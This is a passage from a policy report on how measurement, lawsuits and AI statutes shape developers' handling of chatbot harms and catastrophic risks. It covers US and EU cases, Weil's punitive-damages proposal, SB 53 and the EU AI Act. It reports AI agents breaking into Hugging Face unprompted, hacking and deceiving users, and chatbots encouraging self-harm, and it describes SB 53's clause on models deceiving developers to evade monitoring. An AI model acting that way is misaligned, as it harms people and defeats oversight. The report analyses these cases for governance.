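Measurement clearly explains some of the difference. A reader can recognise an insult in a single answer, whereas dependence develops over many conversations and may look like ordinary enthusiasm at first. But researchers can still study dependence. *Brainrot* describes a four-week study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI of nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users, in which people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Developers already track how much people use their chatbots, because free plans cut users off at a limit. They set that limit to save money, whereas a limit meant to protect users would reduce their traffic.

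Competition can also create demand for a measure. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in September as a reason for common standards.

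However, a measure that people want isn't necessarily a good one. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. Perplexity also misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, and outsiders can't verify the values OpenAI has published.

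### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Companies often face pressure to reduce harms that are easy to measure, so the explanations based on measurement and on incentives usually make the same predictions. A future risk with a reliable test that nobody was pressing developers to use would help tell the two apart. Measurement would be the better explanation if developers ran the test anyway and held back models that failed, while incentives would be the better explanation if they ignored the test.

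Tests of whether an AI model could help someone make biological weapons come closest to a case of measurement without incentives. Leading developers voluntarily tied safeguards to these tests, which supports the view that measurement explains the difference. But the developers did have incentives, because governments had pressed for safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, and a company linked to a biological attack would probably be ruined.

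The reverse case would be a future risk that companies face heavy pressure to reduce but cannot yet measure. If measurement is the main obstacle, they would produce documents and promises but few precautions that work. If incentives matter more, they should soon develop better tests. Long-running AI agents are a possible example, since OpenAI had left long-range autonomy among its research categories in 2025. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that a model in limited internal use had failed in ways existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. But the failures gave the company both a reason to act and examples to learn from, so this case doesn't show whether measurement or incentives matter more.

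Dependence on chatbots may provide a clearer test, although it is a present-day harm. In 2026, China announced rules for human-like chatbots, which Chalkidis and Søgaard say cover mental-risk assessments and limits on usage time. If companies there develop good measures of dependence while companies elsewhere do not, that would suggest that pressure came before measurement.

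## Whether lawsuits can reach harms that have not happened

US courts normally award damages only to people who have already suffered a loss. Lawsuits could still make companies guard against future risks. A judge can order a company to stop doing something dangerous, and a company that pays heavily for a small accident may take more care to avoid a large one. In 2026 several states asked courts for orders that would restrict OpenAI's future models.

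### What a claimant must prove

A claimant in a negligence case must prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Suppose a chatbot tells a man with a heart condition that he can safely stop taking his medicine, and he stops and has a heart attack. He must show that the developer owed its users reasonable care (duty) and failed to take it, perhaps by skipping a medical safety test that its competitors run (breach). He must also show that he would have kept taking the medicine if the developer had been careful (causation), and that he was injured (damage). If he ignores the chatbot and stays healthy, he has no claim, even though the developer was just as careless.

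A product liability claim depends more on the product than on the company's conduct. The claimant must show that the product was defective and that the defect injured her. A product can be defective if its maker could have used a safer design at reasonable cost, or if it lacks a warning. Product liability is in principle a form of strict liability, but in design and warning cases courts often ask what a reasonable maker would have done.

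Both kinds of claim require an injury, and exposure to a danger usually doesn't count as one. Michael Buckley, a railway pipefitter in New York, breathed in asbestos at work and feared he would get cancer. In 1997 the US Supreme Court refused to let him recover damages for emotional distress while he had no symptoms of disease. Some state courts make companies pay for medical check-ups after a dangerous exposure, but they still require an identifiable person whom the company exposed.

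To sue in federal court, a claimant must also have "standing". This means showing a concrete and personal injury that has happened or is imminent, tracing it to the defendant, and showing that a court order would probably help. In 2021 the Supreme Court applied this test to TransUnion, a credit agency that had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The Court allowed only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses to claim damages, because the false match had exposed the other 6,332 only to a risk of harm.

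### Two suits over the dangers of AI

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii and an advocate for AI safety, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2025. He wrote in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that he wanted the court to keep ChatGPT out of Hawaii until OpenAI could show that it had the safety measures it had itself called for. His complaint described threats to the state's jobs, tourism, culture and democracy. According to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025), OpenAI replied that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product.

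The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* in September 2025. The judge called the alleged harms too speculative and italicized "could" and "may" in one allegation after another. Other residents of Hawaii shared any danger Hunt faced, and his expertise did not give him a personal stake. An order against OpenAI might not have helped him either, because other companies could have kept offering similar systems. The judge quoted a California court that had dismissed *Cousart v. OpenAI*, an earlier suit about AI's risks to humanity, and had told the claimants they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

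Hunt was allowed to try again and amended his complaint. In October 2025, OpenAI repeated its argument that possible future harms are not injuries, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025).

The ruling still leaves some ways to sue over future harms. State courts do not have to follow the federal rules on standing, and many are less strict. Legislatures can also make it easier to sue. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii noted that when Congress gives people a procedural right to protect a concrete interest, they can sue without meeting all the usual requirements about how immediate the harm is, but Hunt had no such right.

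### Suits over present-day harms

People already harmed by AI systems have done better in court. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 failed applications to employers that used its hiring software. Workday replied that employers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join an age discrimination claim. The group could be very large, because Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period.

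These rulings put a vendor at risk of paying damages, whereas New York City's bias audit law places no duties on vendors. But the rulings did not settle whether Workday's software discriminates, which the company denies, and they do not show that Workday changed it.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her product claims to proceed where they concerned the app's design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design caused Setzer's death.

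Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25. Garcia's suit was then a year old, but other pressures were more recent. The Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September, California had just passed a law on them, and the day before the announcement two US senators had introduced a bill to ban them for minors. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators. Garcia's suit probably contributed to the decision, because it had drawn reporters and politicians to the problem. Kentucky still sued the company in January 2026, after the ban, as The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports.

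In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the timing is stronger evidence that the lawsuit had an effect. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued in late August. OpenAI said the same day that it would introduce parental controls, and it released them about five weeks later. OpenAI may already have been working on the controls, but the lawsuit very likely affected when it announced them.

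According to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts in late 2025 to improve ChatGPT's answers in sensitive conversations. It also added break reminders and a tool that estimates whether a user is a minor.

A lawsuit can make a company add a feature quickly without showing that the feature works, and the changes may not have fixed the problem. IBTimes UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children* reports Texas's complaint that the parental controls are optional and send alerts only in limited circumstances. Common Sense Media, which rates products for children, gave ChatGPT for Teens more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response. In 25% of cases the chatbot offered no hotline, professional or other resource, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With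 $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026). OpenAI disputed Common Sense Media's methods and said some tests may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active.

Causation will be a central dispute if these cases reach trial. OpenAI has responded to the Raines that their son misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In another case, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after ChatGPT had allegedly fed his delusions. Adams's estate sued in state court, and Soelberg's estate sued in federal court. In April 2026 a federal judge let both suits continue. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, he reasoned that whether ChatGPT caused Adams's death and whether it caused Soelberg's suicide are different questions.

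The number of cases is growing. California's courts have combined the suit over Adams's death with a dozen others against OpenAI. IT-Online reports three more suits in San Francisco, one for the family of a 15-year-old who died by suicide and two for people who say ChatGPT made them psychotic. In a Florida federal court, victims of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University are suing OpenAI because the accused gunman had used ChatGPT. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the company asked the court to dismiss the Florida suits on November 25, 2026.

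### Duties to strangers

An attack in Canada raises the question of whether an AI company must protect people who have never used its product. In February 2026 an attacker killed five children and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had flagged the suspect's account in 2025 but not told the police. According to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*, Canadian regulators called for changes that same month, and OpenAI agreed to new policies on working with Canadian police.

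Families have sued OpenAI over the attack, but their suits did little to bring about the new policies, because the regulators were responding to a newspaper report.

US law does not generally require a company to protect strangers from someone else's crimes, but there are exceptions. In 1976 California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens someone may have to take steps to protect that person. If courts extended a similar duty to chatbot companies, it would also matter for future risks, because someone who used a model to make a biological weapon would mostly harm people with no connection to the developer. Those victims would have to explain why the developer owed them a duty of care.

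### The eight states' suits

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the states share counsel and that the complaints contain large identical passages. Arizona's attorney general is a Democrat and the other seven are Republicans.

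The suits are based mainly on harm to people who already use ChatGPT. The states say OpenAI told the public that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers while the chatbot encouraged self-harm, reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. They claim that OpenAI broke consumer protection laws by misleading users and created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as health or safety. They want civil penalties, damages and the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed. Some also want the company to delete data it took from minors, according to Mint.

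The states can begin a lawsuit more easily than Hunt could. Consumer protection laws usually let an attorney general sue over a misleading claim without first finding a customer who lost money, and a state can ask a court to stop a public nuisance before it hurts more people.

The complaints also describe future risks, as the extracts in Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* show. Kansas lists times when OpenAI's agents hacked other companies and deceived their users. Montana says recent developments make human extinction a credible risk, and closer than people had thought. West Virginia writes of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse".

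Geo News (2026) reports that the demands include a restriction on developing models that can improve themselves, unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values, but it does not specify which states asked for this. Nebraska's request is broader. Its complaint, as quoted by Common Dreams, seeks to stop OpenAI from continuing "unreasonably dangerous activities that experts have warned could harm the economy" or compromise computer systems.

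A court could rule for the states on ChatGPT and still refuse to limit self-improving models. Judges are supposed to fit an order to the wrong the claimant has proved. If Iowa proves that OpenAI misled parents about a chatbot, the obvious remedy is an order to stop misleading them, and a limit on self-improving models would need a separate justification. The public nuisance claim is a better basis for such a limit, but the state would have to show that the models themselves endanger the public. The judge would also need a way to tell whether OpenAI had complied, and researchers have no accepted test that can show a model is aligned.

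OpenAI says that its protections for young users lead the industry and that it wants policies for all AI companies instead of just one. On December 4, Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) still described the states' claims as allegations. As far as public reports show, no court had ruled by then on the request about self-improving models.

### Other requests to restrict new models

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, filing the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) on June 1. Others followed the eight states in the autumn.

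| Claimant | Date in 2026 | Main harm alleged | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | June 1; motion on September 28 | Deception of users; harm to children | No new models without independent safeguards and approval |
| Eight states | October 14 | Deception of users; harm to children and others | Penalties and safer products; reported limit on self-improving models |
| Texas | October 23 | Deception of users; harm to children | An independent evaluator's approval before any release in Texas |
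| Four nonprofit groups | November | Break-ins and other acts by AI agents | Court orders against five frontier developers |
| California | November 16 | Unsafe development and testing | Changes to OpenAI's practices; surrender of profits |
| Oregon | November 17 | Harm to children | At least $2.035 billion |

Florida is asking for an order that would last only while the case continues. OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back to state court, so the strict federal rules on standing don't apply. According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI*, Florida argues that it needs to show only a "clear legal right" to the order, which it can do by showing that it will probably win. The consumer law it relies on provides for statewide orders, but it is doubtful that a Florida judge could use that law to control training in California.

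OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models three days before Florida filed the motion, so the motion can't have caused the pause. The order Florida wants would still make a difference, because it would require an outsider to approve OpenAI's decision to resume, which the company now makes on its own.

Florida relies heavily on OpenAI's own warnings. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) quotes the motion's claim that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". Sam Altman had told the UN Security Council that OpenAI should not train models unless it had an extremely strong case that people could keep control of them. One risk of using the warnings this way is that companies may make fewer statements about danger if they expect prosecutors to quote them.

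California's suit, unlike Florida's, centres on the July break-in at Hugging Face, which AI agents carried out without anyone's instruction. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes the attorney general's office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. The state calls the company's practices a public nuisance that endangers critical infrastructure and the public. OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). It pointed to its technical reports and stronger safeguards since July. OpenAI took those steps before California sued, although it may have expected a suit.

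The nonprofit groups avoid the criticism of singling out one company, because Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. It cites incidents such as an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. An order against all five companies would also partly answer the objection in Hunt's case that rivals would carry on. But under California's unfair competition law, private claimants, unlike the attorney general, must have lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter the practice it is suing over, so the groups may meet it.

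The largest sums at stake still concern harm to children. Freedom Bunker reports that Oregon based its figure on the number of children in the state who use ChatGPT or have access to it. *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), on the AI litigation tracker Chat GPT Is Eating the World, puts a recent settlement with Facebook over social media addiction at $16.7 billion. Most of the demands about future models are for a court order and include no dollar figure for the risk. OpenAI therefore has a clearer financial reason to fix ChatGPT for teenagers than to change how it trains its next model.

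### Punitive damages for small accidents

In 2024, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed a response to the judgment-proof problem that would make developers pay for risks before a disaster happens. He calls a risk uninsurable if no company or insurer could pay for the disaster, or if no court would be left to hear the claim. Under his proposal, when a smaller accident shows that a developer took such a risk, the developer would pay the victim ordinary compensation and would also pay punitive damages for the disaster that could have happened.

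Suppose a developer releases a model that creates $10 million of expected uninsurable harm, for example a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion disaster. The same flaw has a 1-in-100 chance of causing an accident that a court can compensate, such as an AI agent that steals $1 million to finish a task. If *H* is the expected uninsurable harm and *q* is the chance of the smaller accident, the punitive award should be

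*H* / *q* = $10 million / 0.01 = $1 billion.

The developer then expects to pay 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million, which equals the expected harm. Suppose a precaution costs $4 million and halves both risks. With ordinary damages alone, it would save the developer $5,000 (0.5% of $1 million), so a company that cared only about money would skip it. With the punitive award, it would save another $5 million, so the company would take it.

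The award must depend on how the two risks are related. A cheaper fix, such as a spending limit, might halve the chance of theft but do nothing to prevent the disaster. If the award then stayed at $1 billion, the developer's expected payment would fall by $5 million, although the public would be in almost as much danger as before. A court could correct this by recalculating the award with the new 0.5% chance, which would raise it to $2 billion and remove the saving. Weil therefore wants courts to consider how far a precaution against the smaller accident would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. Courts would need good estimates of both risks to do this.

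Estimates of the expected uninsurable harm don't exist. If one expert put it at $10 million and another at $100,000, the award for the same accident would be $1 billion under the first estimate and $10 million under the second. Jurors would have to choose between these estimates of a harm that has never happened.

The Constitution may be another obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court wrote that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. An award of $1 billion for a $1 million theft would be a thousand times the compensation. Weil's supporters can point to a 1993 case in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But the Court ruled in 2007 that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case, and nearly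 all victims of an AI catastrophe would be outside it. Most states also reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement Weil would drop.

If the risk is large enough, a company can't pay the award itself. The company in the earlier example was worth $800 billion and had a 0.1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. It could not pay $4.2 trillion of that damage, so the expected uninsurable harm is $4.2 billion. If the chance of a smaller accident were 1 in 100, the award would be $420 billion, more than half the company's value.

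The proposal also needs a smaller accident to happen first. The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that loss of control can produce one, since the victim was a company that could sue and the damage was far short of a catastrophe. A biological attack might happen without a smaller accident before it. A model could refuse to help thousands of amateurs and then help one competent group, whose attack would be the first sign of the problem.

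### Strict liability or negligence

Weil also proposes that courts treat the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. Courts already treat blasting with dynamite this way, and a company that blasts must pay for the damage even if it was careful. This is stricter than product liability, which requires a defect. Victims of an AI accident would not have to prove what the developer should have done differently.

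In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, at least if judges see AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, claimants would have to prove that a company was negligent in how it tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its system. This is difficult while the industry is still working out what reasonable care means. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing, as he says it has in computer security.

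Claimants may not need to explain how a model works to prove negligence. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that fact alone. Her argument works well when everyone agrees on what the machine should have done, but less well when an AI agent finds a new way to do damage, because the court has no equally clear rule for what the developer should have prevented.

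Several companies may also share responsibility for a harm. One may train a model, another may host it, and a third may build it into an agent that a customer uses. Axios describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a fitness class that was full. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. If each company can plausibly blame another, each has less reason to pay for precautions.

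### The European Union's product liability directive

The European Union holds companies strictly liable for defective products and has extended this rule to software. Its new product liability directive covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly includes AI systems. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link probably exists. US claimants in chatbot cases have no general presumption of this kind.

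The directive still requires damage, which can be death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage or the loss of personal data. The family of a teenager who died after using a chatbot could claim under it if they could show that the product was defective and contributed to the death. A job applicant could not use it against a biased hiring tool, because discrimination alone does not create liability under the directive, and would have to rely on discrimination law instead. The directive also excludes pure financial loss, so it strengthens the incentive to prevent only some present-day harms.

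European courts have occasionally treated a risk as enough for liability. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that when a batch of pacemakers was unusually likely to fail, every pacemaker in it could count as defective, even one that had not failed, and the maker could owe the cost of replacing it. The patients needed surgery to remove the danger, so they had a definite cost to claim. People who fear that someone will use an AI model to make a weapon have no comparable expense.

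## Which harms the law now requires companies to audit and report

Legislatures can require precautions before anyone is harmed, which courts seldom do. The first such rules for AI mostly covered present-day harms, such as biased hiring. Since 2025, however, Colorado has repealed its main duties on AI discrimination and the European Union has postponed its own. Over the same period, the EU began to apply its rules for the most capable models, and California, New York and Illinois passed laws on catastrophic risks. Many states have still acted on present-day harms, though, by passing laws to protect children from chatbots.

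### Colorado's discrimination law

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad US law on AI discrimination. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions. According to *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), a guide by the law firm Jones Walker, companies using such systems would also have had to assess each system's impact every year and report any discrimination they found to the state attorney general within 90 days. These duties would have amounted to something like a bias audit and an incident report for the same present-day harm.

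None of these duties took effect. Legislators first delayed them to June 30, 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, mainly on free speech grounds. The US Justice Department moved to join the case on equal protection grounds, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. In May Colorado repealed the law and replaced it with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which passed the state Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6.

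The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers software that materially influences decisions about jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance, health care and public services. Suppose a landlord rejects an applicant partly because a program gave her a low score. The landlord must have told applicants that it uses the program, and must send her a plain explanation within 30 days. She can correct false data about herself, but not the score. She can also ask for a review by a person with authority to overrule the program, but the landlord has to provide one only to the extent that it is "commercially reasonable".

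The program's developer must tell the landlord what the program is for, what kinds of data it was trained on and what its limitations are. Both companies must keep records for three years, as National Law Review's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* explains. But the law does not require either company to test whether the program gives Black applicants lower scores, or to tell the state if it does.

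Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, and Colorado's consumer law can count each affected consumer as a separate violation. A landlord that failed to explain 500 rejections could in theory owe $10 million.

Companies have some time before they risk a penalty. *Clock is ticking on Colorado's new AI rules* (Luitel, 2026) describes a court order that xAI and the state agreed to. After the attorney general adopts final rules, xAI has 28 days to ask the judge to block the law. The state can't pursue any violation that occurs before the judge rules on that request or within 14 days after the ruling. If the judge ruled on April 1, for example, a landlord could ignore the law until April 15 without risking a state penalty.

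The attorney general has also said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that such a statement does not bind the state, and asks for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties.

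### Europe's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, grading students and deciding who gets credit. A company that sells such a system must check its training data for bias, manage its risks, document how it works and report serious incidents. Public bodies, and companies that use AI to assess credit or price life and health insurance, must evaluate how a system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. Fines for most breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

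These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A vendor of hiring software in Europe still has to expect an audit of its data, unlike the companies that prepared for Colorado's first law. However, regulators cannot fine the vendor under these provisions until December 2027.

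### Federal discrimination law in the United States

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The EEOC decided in September to close its pending disparate-impact complaints. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own regulations for organisations that receive federal money.

Workers can still sue over disparate impact, but the EEOC no longer investigates these claims for them. The EEOC has the power to demand an employer's hiring records before anyone sues. A rejected applicant usually has to file a lawsuit and get past the employer's motion to dismiss before she can see how other applicants fared.

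Some states have moved in the opposite direction. Since October 2025, California's civil rights regulations have required employers to keep data from automated hiring tools for four years. They also make an employer's bias tests, or the lack of them, relevant evidence in a discrimination case, which gives employers a reason to test even though the regulations don't require it. In Illinois, an amendment to the Human Rights Act has barred employers since January 2026 from using AI in a way that has the effect of discriminating. Texas took the federal side with an AI law, also in force since January 2026, that prohibits developing AI with the intent to discriminate illegally and provides that a disparate impact alone does not prove intent.

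### Intimate images and companion chatbots

Lawmakers have been much more willing to add duties when the victims are children or the targets of sexual abuse. The federal Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, websites and apps that host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can seek civil penalties from those that don't. The act doesn't require audits or incident reports, and the platform that must remove an image may not belong to the company whose model made it.

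New York's law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they are talking to a machine. National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* lists later chatbot safety laws in Colorado, Georgia, Nebraska and Oregon. Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) reports that Texas's AI law bans developing AI that encourages people to kill or harm themselves.

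From July 2027, California's law also requires operators to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how often they referred users to crisis services, and the office must publish the data on its website. The number of referrals is an imperfect measure of safety because a high number could mean that the chatbot recognises distress well, or that it attracts or causes a lot of it. Users injured by a violation of the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so enforcement does not depend entirely on the attorney general.

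### The EU's rules for the most capable models

The AI Act's main rules on future risks cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The EU presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Developers must test these models, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These duties began in August 2025, and in August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine developers who break them. The maximum fine is again €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

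A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Under the code, developers write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each model. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show another way that it complies with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The EU did not postpone these rules when it postponed those for high-risk systems, so European law currently requires more of frontier developers on catastrophic misuse than of hiring software vendors on bias.

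### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. The law defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, ten times the EU's figure. A "large" frontier developer and its affiliates also had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

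A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides which capabilities are dangerous, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. When it releases a new model, the company must publish a summary of its tests for catastrophic risk, which can be part of a system card. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

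The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

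The law requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish but largely lets them choose what to commit to. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill sets no particular standards for how developers manage risk. A company can change an inconvenient commitment as long as it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. It faces a penalty only if it violates the version in force.

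The penalty under SB 53 is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. For a company with $500 million in revenue, that is 0.2% of annual revenue. Under the EU's rules, a company with $20 billion in revenue would risk up to $600 million, or 3%, for a serious breach. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents under SB 53, but the act sets penalties only for large ones.

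The first public accusation came within weeks, in February 2026, when a watchdog called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released a model without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI denied breaking the law. The dispute shows why a company might now prefer a vague framework, since the attorney general can enforce every precise commitment.

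### New York, Illinois and outside auditors

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the New York law and a similar one in Illinois as inspired by SB 53.

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, will require certain large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the mid-2025 draft of California's SB 53 included annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The final law only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors. No US law yet in force requires a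 frontier developer to let an outsider check its precautions against catastrophe. New York City, by contrast, has required outside audits of hiring tools since 2023, although it has hardly enforced the rule.

The auditors will need to be competent and independent. AB 1405, a California bill, would require AI auditors to register with the state and would give the public a way to report auditor misconduct. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let private organisations certify AI models and given developers that obtained a certificate some protection in injury lawsuits. California enacted SB 813 in 2026, according to Mills (2026) in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. Developers have an incentive to earn a voluntary certificate only if the legal protection, or the customers it attracts, are worth more than the cost of passing.

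### What counts as a reportable incident

Under the EU's AI Act, an incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers present-day harms as well as catastrophes, because harm to one person is enough and illegal discrimination can count. The code of practice for frontier models gives developers two days to report disruption of infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other cases. The deadlines for high-risk systems are similar but will have little effect until the postponed duties begin.

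SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

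Developers must report such an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The table applies both sets of rules to imagined events.

| Event | EU rules | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool illegally rejects older applicants | Reportable once the high-risk duties begin | Not reportable |
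| A teenager dies after a frontier developer's chatbot encouraged self-harm | Probably reportable within 10 days | Not reportable unless the developer had lost control of the model |
| Thieves copy a frontier model's weights and nobody is injured | Reportable within 5 days under the code | Not reportable |
| An AI agent escapes a test and steals $10 million | Probably reportable within 5 days under the code | Reportable only if it meets every condition of the deception clause |
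| A model helps a terrorist group release a pathogen that kills 60 people | Reportable within 10 days | Reportable within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are still in danger |

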